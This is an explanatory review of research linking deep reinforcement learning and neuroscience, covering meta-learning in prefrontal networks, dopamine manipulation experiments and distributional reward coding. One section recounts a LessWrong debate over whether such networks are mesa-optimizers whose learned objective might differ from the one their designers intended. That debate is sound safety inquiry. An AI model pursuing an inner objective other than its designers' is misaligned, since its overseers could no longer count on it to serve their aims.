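*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from action to deliberation. Its network can take "mental actions", such as recalling a memory or simulating a move. Each returns some information but carries a small penalty, and the network learns which ones are worth taking. When the network chose between two pictures, its activity alternated between representing the value of one and the value of the other, as activity in macaque OFC had in earlier recordings. Both switched less often when the chosen picture was worth more. But reproducing existing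 recordings can't show that dopamine trained the macaques' OFC.

### Whether dopamine is the teacher

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) manipulated dopamine neurons directly. Their mice had spent four to six weeks learning a version of the two-step task. A mouse poked its nose into a left or right port, which opened either an upper or a lower port where it might get water. When the upper port was likely to give water, the lower one was unlikely to, and the two swapped from time to time.

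The recordings were consistent with the 2018 theory. If a mouse had just received water at the upper port, its dopamine neurons responded less when the lower port opened on the next trial. The mice had evidently learned that the two ports were linked, and the dopamine signal reflected this.

The researchers then used light to activate the dopamine neurons of seven mice on a quarter of trials. Activating them just after a mouse chose left or right made it more likely to repeat that choice. Activating them when the mouse found out whether it would get water had no detectable effect on the next choice, although the natural dopamine responses were largest at this moment. The Bayes factor was 0.048, so the data were about 21 times more likely if the stimulation had no effect than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the same moment in seven other mice also had no detectable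 effect, with a Bayes factor of 0.062, or about 16 to 1 in favor of no effect.

Weak light can't explain these results, because in separate tests mice poked a port repeatedly to get the stimulation and avoided actions that brought on the inhibition. Real water did strongly influence the next choice. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues concluded that water affected the choices of these trained mice by showing them which port was currently good, and that the dopamine burst it caused played no part in this.

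The result counts against the version of the 2018 theory in which dopamine carries reward information to the PFC, because an artificial dopamine burst should then have had the same effect as a real reward. It doesn't rule out the basic version, in which reward information can reach the PFC through the senses and dopamine changes synapses too slowly to affect the next choice. But slow synaptic change can't easily explain why a burst just after the first choice affected behavior on the next trial.

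Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model that accounts for both effects. Its recurrent network, which represents the PFC, learns by predicting what the animal will observe next, without using rewards as a training signal. A second network represents the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, and learns from dopamine which action to take. A dopamine burst after the mouse chooses left strengthens that choice, but a burst after it pokes the upper port strengthens only poking that port when it opens, which doesn't affect the next choice between left and right.

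This model keeps the division between slow plasticity and fast activity but proposes a different teaching signal for the PFC. The experiment can't show which model is right about that signal, because the mice had finished their training before the researchers manipulated their dopamine neurons.

None of these studies disrupted dopamine throughout initial training, as the 2018 paper had proposed. Even that experiment would need recordings from the PFC to be decisive, because animals without normal dopamine signals should choose badly under both models. If Wang and colleagues are right, the animals' PFC should also fail to learn which port is currently good. If Blanco-Pozo and colleagues are right, the PFC could still learn this by prediction, provided the animals got enough experience of both ports.

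### The dispute over mesa-optimization

In 2020 the theory started an argument among people concerned with AI safety. Adam Scholl wrote about it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, drawing on the 2018 paper and a podcast interview with Botvinick. In the interview, Botvinick said that you start with one learning algorithm and another "kind of... emerges, out of, like out of thin air". Scholl reported that Botvinick's group had not set out to build a system that learns to learn. Learning to learn seemed to require only a network with memory, training by RL and a series of related tasks.

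Scholl saw this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, in which a trained system itself searches for ways to meet an objective. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The danger is that the system's objective might differ from the one its designers intended. If mesa-optimization arises whenever a few common conditions hold, designers could produce it by accident. One reader called the finding evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid. A LessWrong moderator featured the post.

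Rohin Shah, who did his doctoral research in AI at Berkeley, replied that basic RL theory predicts the result. The best policy in a bandit task must depend on past rewards, and RL tends to find good policies, so a network with memory should learn to explore first and then settle on the better arm. Shah agreed that one could call this a learning algorithm, but he objected that readers were treating an expected result as surprising.

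Bayes' rule makes the objection precise:

new odds of search = old odds × P(result | search) / P(result | no search)

Suppose a network would master the bandit task 99% of the time if it searched internally and 98% of the time if it didn't. Its success would then multiply the odds that it searches internally by only about 1.01. After Shah's comment, the reader who had been impressed became less sure, and the moderator withdrew the endorsement. Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimization.

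Scholl doubted that the result had been so obvious. Most of the 2018 authors had already published on machine learning, yet they presented the effect as a discovery. Scholl also pointed out that the OpenAI paper on the same method described its agent as a learning algorithm, and he found it hard to imagine how that agent could find its way out of new mazes without searching. Shah answered that the OpenAI paper presented a method that worked and did not call the result surprising. He could not explain why the DeepMind researchers were surprised, and he conceded that their surprise counted against his view that any RL researcher would have expected the result.

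Much of the disagreement came from the word "search". Shah argued that if any system that adapts to what it observes counts as searching, then every generally intelligent agent trained by RL is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could provide evidence for or against this. If search means considering possible actions and evaluating them against a goal, researchers have to examine the network's computation, because a network might perform well without searching.

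Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, gave an example of how that could happen. The network might choose at random 10% of the time and otherwise choose the image that had recently brought the most reward. It would adapt to new images without considering or evaluating any plans.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that such a crude rule would perform worse than the best strategy and would need only a single unit to keep track of the winner. Citing the 2019 review and the work of Ortega's group, Gwern argued that these networks learn to approximate Bayesian inference and that their activity keeps a summary of the evidence so far. This is a good answer to the claim that the networks use a crude rule, but it doesn't show that they search. A network can keep a count of wins and losses for each arm and apply a fixed rule to the counts. Gwern also quoted Duff's 2002 description, previously used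 in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which compares training to compiling a program. On that description, the heavy computation needed to find a good learning strategy happens in advance and the agent then runs the result, so the search may be over before the agent meets its first new task.

Scholl had also cited an experiment designed to distinguish model-free learning from planning, whose results seemed to favor planning. The two-step task serves this purpose, but Blanco-Pozo and colleagues later showed that its characteristic pattern can arise without planning. Their network made the choices expected of a model-based learner without comparing the likely consequences of its actions. It tracked which port was good and had learned which choice to make in each case. Similarly, the R² of 0.89 in the 2018 paper shows that the network's predictions reflected the structure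 of the task, but not that the network planned.

Researchers can get better evidence by examining or changing a network's internal workings. Lan and colleagues switched off small groups of units in their navigation networks. Switching off the units most closely tied to choosing directions hurt performance most when the network could only use directions, and switching off those tied to choosing objects hurt it most when the network could only use objects. Chen and colleagues could see every internal action their network took, and they found that it explored promising routes first when it planned. But they had given it a way to query a model of the task, so it is not an example of search emerging without being designed in.

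The safety concern also depends on the objective a system optimizes for. One commenter on Scholl's post noted that the networks' inner learning algorithm appeared to optimize for the same rewards as the training, which had favored it for that reason. Abram Demski, who also took part in the discussion, thought the evidence for mesa-optimization was slight and that the systems in question might not count as examples under some definitions. But thinking about the issue had led him to expect that systems' objectives would often differ from their designers'.

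## The 2020 case for deep reinforcement learning in neuroscience

By 2020, neuroscientists were using both parts of deep RL, deep learning and reinforcement learning, but mostly separately. They compared deep networks trained on labeled images with the visual system, and they used reinforcement learning to explain dopamine. Botvinick and colleagues argue in the 2020 review that each approach leaves out what the other explains. A network that learns to label photographs develops its own internal representation of them, but it has no goals, and its answers don't affect what it sees next. A classic RL model has goals, but the modeler usually decides in advance which states the animal can tell apart.

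A deep RL agent has to learn how to represent situations and how to act in them at the same time. Rewards shape how the network represents a situation, and that representation affects what it can learn from the next reward. An image classifier treats two pictures as similar if they have the same label, whereas DQN tends to treat two Atari screens as similar if they have similar consequences for the game.

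Botvinick and colleagues also make the stronger claim that combining deep learning with reinforcement learning (RL) produces effects that neither shows alone. Their two main examples are meta-reinforcement learning and distributional RL, in which an agent learns the spread of possible rewards instead of only their average.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications" describes deep RL as a framework and presents the huge number of ways to fill in its details as an advantage. This flexibility makes deep RL a good source of hypotheses, but no single experiment could refute the framework. Experiments can only test particular proposals made within it.

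The review could cite few such tests. Song and colleagues (2017) used RL to train a recurrent network on decision tasks that other researchers had given to monkeys. In one task, the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value of the chosen option, others tracked the value of one of the juices, and others tracked which juice the monkey chose. Units in the network showed very similar patterns. Banino and colleagues (2018) combined supervised learning with deep RL to train an agent to navigate. They found that grid-like representations helped the agent reach its goals more effectively. These representations resemble activity in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation.

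### Learning the spread of rewards

An ordinary RL agent learns one number for each state, the average reward to expect. A distributional agent has many predictors, or channels, which learn from the same rewards but give different weights to good and bad surprises. If a channel currently predicts V and the reward is r, it updates its prediction as follows:

V ← V + α⁺(r − V) if r is greater than V

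V ← V + α⁻(r − V) if r is less than V

The step sizes α⁺ and α⁻ are small positive numbers. An ordinary agent uses the same step size in both cases.

Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with even odds. A channel stops drifting when its average upward step equals its average downward step:

½ × α⁺ × (10 − V) = ½ × α⁻ × V, so V = 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

A channel whose upward steps are three times as large as its downward steps settles at 7.5. A channel with equal steps settles at the average, 5, and one whose downward steps are three times as large as its upward steps settles at 2.5. If the reward were always exactly 5, all three channels would settle at 5. The channels together can therefore distinguish a gamble from a sure thing with the same average, which a single average can't do.

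Statisticians call these settling points expectiles, and a full set of them determines the whole distribution. When rewards arrive over many steps, each channel uses the usual temporal-difference error, except that it draws its estimate of the next state's value from the whole set of predictions for that state.

Distributional RL helps even an agent whose only goal is the highest average reward, partly because it produces better representations. A network that predicts only averages isn't trained to distinguish two screens with the same average outcome, but a network that predicts the whole spread is, if one of them is riskier. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, report that the method can at least double the performance of deep RL systems. When they reconstructed Ms. Pac-Man screens from the activity in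 each network's last layer, the reconstructions were much better for the distributional network. According to the review, the large gains appear in deep RL but not in simpler systems that store values in a table or use fixed features, which makes distributional RL a good example of an effect that depends on combining deep learning with reinforcement learning.

### The dopamine recordings

If the brain works this way, the same drop of juice should excite some dopamine neurons and quiet others. In the example above, a reward of 5 produces errors of −2.5, 0 and +2.5 in the three channels. On the standard theory, all the neurons compare the reward with the same average, so they should respond in the same direction.

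The data to test this already existed. Clara Starkweather, then a graduate student in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, had met Botvinick at a summer course in Shanghai. She told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that his group later contacted her to test its theories on mouse data. The resulting paper reanalyzed recordings from the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons.

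In one experiment, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, chosen at random, from 0.1 to 20 microliters. The researchers estimated a reversal point for each of 40 dopamine neurons, the amount at which the neuron's response changed from a drop in firing to a rise. Some neurons reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. When the mice received 5 microliters, 13 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 significantly below it.

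In another experiment, five mice smelled odors that signaled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. On the standard theory, the response to the 50% odor should fall at the same relative position between the responses to the other two in every neuron. But 10 of 31 neurons were significantly optimistic, meaning their response to the 50% odor was closer to their response to the 90% odor, and 9 were significantly pessimistic. Chance would have produced about three such neurons in total.

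These differences were not just noise, because a neuron's reversal point in half of the trials predicted its reversal point in the other half, with a correlation of 0.58. They also didn't seem to come from mice expecting more reward on some days than on others. A neuron's optimism was unrelated to how eagerly the mouse licked in anticipation, and the same animal had both optimistic and pessimistic neurons.

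A harder alternative to exclude is that all the neurons share one prediction but amplify good and bad surprises differently. Some methods of analysis would then show differences in reversal points that don't exist. But Dabney and colleagues found that neurons that amplified good surprises more also had higher reversal points, which this alternative doesn't predict. The channel with a ratio of 3:1 settles at a higher value in the same way.

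The researchers then treated each neuron's reversal point and asymmetry as an expectile and searched for the distribution of rewards that best fitted all 40. The distribution they found reproduced several peaks of the one the mice had experienced. The same procedure failed on a simulation of the standard theory.

This is strong evidence that dopamine activity contains the information, but not that mice use it, since nobody had manipulated the optimistic or pessimistic neurons to see whether choices changed. The simulations that matched the mice stored their values in a table, without a deep network, so the recordings support the distributional learning rule but don't test whether it improves the brain's representations as it does in Atari agents. In a blog post quoted by The Independent, DeepMind's researchers said only that they "speculate" that the brain uses the code because it speeds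 up learning.

### The same code in the cortex

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked for the distributional code in macaques. Two animals chose between pictures that signaled different chances of a reward. The researchers focused on the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, because 41 of the 213 neurons they recorded there encoded reward prediction errors.

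Those 41 neurons also ranged from pessimistic to optimistic. A neuron's reversal point for one set of pictures predicted its reversal point for another set with the same chances of reward (a correlation of 0.41), so the neurons were not merely responding to how a picture looked. As in the mice, neurons that amplified good surprises more had higher reversal points. This correlation was also 0.41, so each measure accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. With so few neurons and such noisy estimates, it is hard to say how much of the remaining variation is real.

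The mouse study had measured how strongly neurons responded to surprises, but the theory is about how much they learn from them. Muller and colleagues tested this with recordings from a task in which the values of four cues kept changing. Optimistic neurons should raise their predictions quickly after a good surprise and lower them slowly after a bad one. A model that gave each neuron separate learning rates and response strengths for good and bad surprises predicted the activity of 94 neurons better than models that left out either difference. The balance between a neuron's two learning rates was also consistent across the two halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.62.

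The researchers found no consistent diversity in the orbitofrontal cortex or the lateral prefrontal cortex. In the first task, however, only 7 of 140 orbitofrontal neurons and 26 of 257 lateral prefrontal neurons encoded prediction errors, too few to support or contradict the theory.

### Other explanations for the diversity

Dopamine neurons could also differ because they serve different parts of the brain. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* (2020) reports that dopamine signals in three regions of the striatum all resembled temporal-difference errors, but with a positive or negative bias that depended on the region. Signals in the dorsolateral striatum switched from negative to positive at smaller rewards, as a pessimistic neuron's would. This pattern could arise because each region needs a differently adjusted signal, even if no region receives the full distribution.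 The paper leaves open whether the bias is related to distributional RL. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), by Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, likewise reports that distinct groups of dopamine neurons carry different amounts of information about reward and behavior.

Some dopamine neurons may also encode errors about one type of reward more than another, according to preliminary evidence in *Reward Bases* (2024). An animal could then adapt at once when it became thirsty instead of hungry, by giving more weight to predictions about water. This specialization probably can't explain the mouse results by itself, because the mice received only water. A neuron that specialized in food should respond weakly to every amount of water, not switch from negative to positive at an unusual amount.

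Dabney and colleagues did not explain where the asymmetry comes from. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) proposes that asymmetric errors arise from the way neurons normalize reward signals. If the neurons differ in their settings, their responses range from optimistic to pessimistic. This would support distributional RL rather than replace it.

A more basic challenge comes from a model called ANCCR, which holds that dopamine neurons signal whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one, rather than a prediction error. If that is right, the distributional theory starts from the wrong account of dopamine. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports recent support for the prediction-error account from Uchida's laboratory. The researchers stimulated a class of neurons in the striatum whose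 activity rises with expected reward. Even in mice that had received no training, dopamine neurons responded with a burst followed by a delayed dip, in effect subtracting the earlier value from the current one, as the temporal-difference formula requires. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, replied that the finding doesn't entirely rule out his model, which also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one.

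### Six topics for research

Botvinick and colleagues list six areas where they expect deep RL to help neuroscience. One is representation, which raises the question of how much of what the cortex represents comes from reward and how much from prediction. Useful representations are hard to learn from reward alone. A chess player receives reward only once per game, which gives little information about the opening moves, and a representation shaped by one task may be useless for the next. Engineers therefore often train an agent to predict its future observations as well. The brain may do something similar, but reward clearly has some influence, since it affects neural responses even in the primary visual cortex.

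In memory research, deep RL raises the question of which experiences the brain replays. The hippocampus, a region essential for memory, replays some experiences more than others, as do some later versions of DQN.

To encourage exploration, many agents receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. But almost every camera image is new in some detail, so the agent needs a way to measure which differences matter. Neuroscientists could study how animals measure this, or whether animals explore more like meta-trained networks, which sometimes try actions that test a hypothesis.

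For social cognition, one can ask whether the brain's reward signal already includes what other people receive. Lee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning*, describe agents with a reward of this kind. With two players, it is:

subjective reward = own reward − envy × (amount the other is ahead) − guilt × (amount one is ahead oneself)

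Suppose a player with a guilt weight of 0.6 can take 6 and leave the other player 2, or share so that both get 4. Taking 6 is worth only 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 3.6 to that player, less than the 4 from sharing. In simulations, agents with a high guilt weight learned to cooperate more easily than selfish agents. Brain scans have shown that both kinds of inequality affect activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, regions that also respond to ordinary rewards.

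Researchers who study cognitive control ask how the brain directs its own activity, such as when a person overrides a habit. Some deep RL agents have a high level that chooses goals, such as making coffee, and a low level that carries out steps, such as grinding the beans. In some designs, the high level incurs a penalty whenever it intervenes. Researchers could test whether people weigh a similar penalty before they interrupt a routine.

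The remaining topic is model-based RL. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, planned ahead using values it had learned without a model, but its designers gave it the rules of the game. Later agents learned their own models. In 2020 it was still unclear whether an agent could learn that a rock will shatter a window without trying to predict where every piece of glass will land.

### Choosing between habit and planning

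Lee and colleagues, one of whom worked at DeepMind, argue that most deep RL agents lack the brain's ability to adjust from moment to moment how much it relies on model-free habits and how much on model-based plans. Brain-imaging studies link this arbitration to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe.

The decision depends on how reliable each system has recently been. Reward prediction errors show how well the habit system is doing. State prediction errors, which measure how unexpected the latest state was, do the same for the planning system. If rewards are still hard to predict but the model predicts states well, planning gains influence. But planning takes effort, so the brain relies on habit when the environment is stable enough for habits to work, or so unstable that the model does no better than habit.

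Kim and Lee (2025), in *Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents*, built an agent called Meta-Dyna around this idea. It combines two values for each action, with a weight P that depends on the two systems' reliability:

value = P × planned value + (1 − P) × habitual value

For example, when a bridge closes on a driver's usual route, the habitual value of that route is still 10, but its planned value is only 2. Both systems value the detour at 5. With P at 0.5, the usual route is worth 6, so the driver still takes it. After a few bad trips, the habit system looks less reliable and P rises to 0.8. The usual route is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, so the driver takes the detour.

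Kim and Lee tested Meta-Dyna on a version of the two-step task, a grid world and a multi-goal version of the Atari game Pong. Meta-Dyna earned more reward than the RL algorithms they compared it with, and needed fewer trials to succeed. The results show that an arbitrator can be useful in changing environments, but they don't show that designers have to build one in.

The critique fairly describes most agents. Even EfficientZero V2 plans before every move, so it never decides whether planning is worthwhile. But the critique is weaker as an objection to deep RL in general. The 2020 review already cited a system that learns through RL whether and how deeply to plan, and the network that Chen and colleagues later built learned which mental actions were worth taking. Lee and colleagues themselves note that planning isn't always more efficient, and that one model-free agent could pursue goals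 that hadn't appeared in its training.

### The caveats in the review

Botvinick and colleagues are more cautious about human learning in 2020 than they were in 2019. They repeat their earlier reply about slow learning, but concede that deep RL has not been shown to match people's ability to adapt flexibly to new situations by drawing on a large store of background knowledge. Researchers didn't yet understand why some agents had adapted systematically to situations that looked quite new while others had failed. Lake's group had made much the same point about background knowledge in 2016.

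Another weakness of deep reinforcement learning is its handling of long delays between actions and rewards. If a decision brings a reward only after hundreds of other actions, the agent has to work out which action led to it. Discounting makes this harder. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away adds only about 0.005 to the current value. People can often connect a result with a decision they made months earlier, and the review suggests that neuroscience could help with this problem.

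The learning algorithm may be biologically unrealistic. Nearly all deep RL systems adjust their weights by backpropagation, which passes the error backward through the network. Synapses mainly carry signals in one direction, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has an equivalent of backpropagation. Several groups have proposed circuits that could approximate it.

Engineers also have different aims from neuroscientists. They adopt whatever improves performance, including many techniques that no brain could plausibly use. They have had little reason to ask how a learner could run on as little energy as a brain, or how genes could pass knowledge from one generation to the next. Botvinick and colleagues still expect high-level ideas to carry over to neuroscience. Distributional RL did, because its learning rule needs only separate step sizes for good and bad surprises and makes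 predictions that researchers can check in single neurons.

<!-- Note to the editor: Lowet et al. (2025) is left out because the researcher reported that the tool barred the paper and said not to seek it elsewhere, which seems to cover the preprint too. Cross et al. (2021) and Tomov et al. (2023) are left out because no page covers them. -->
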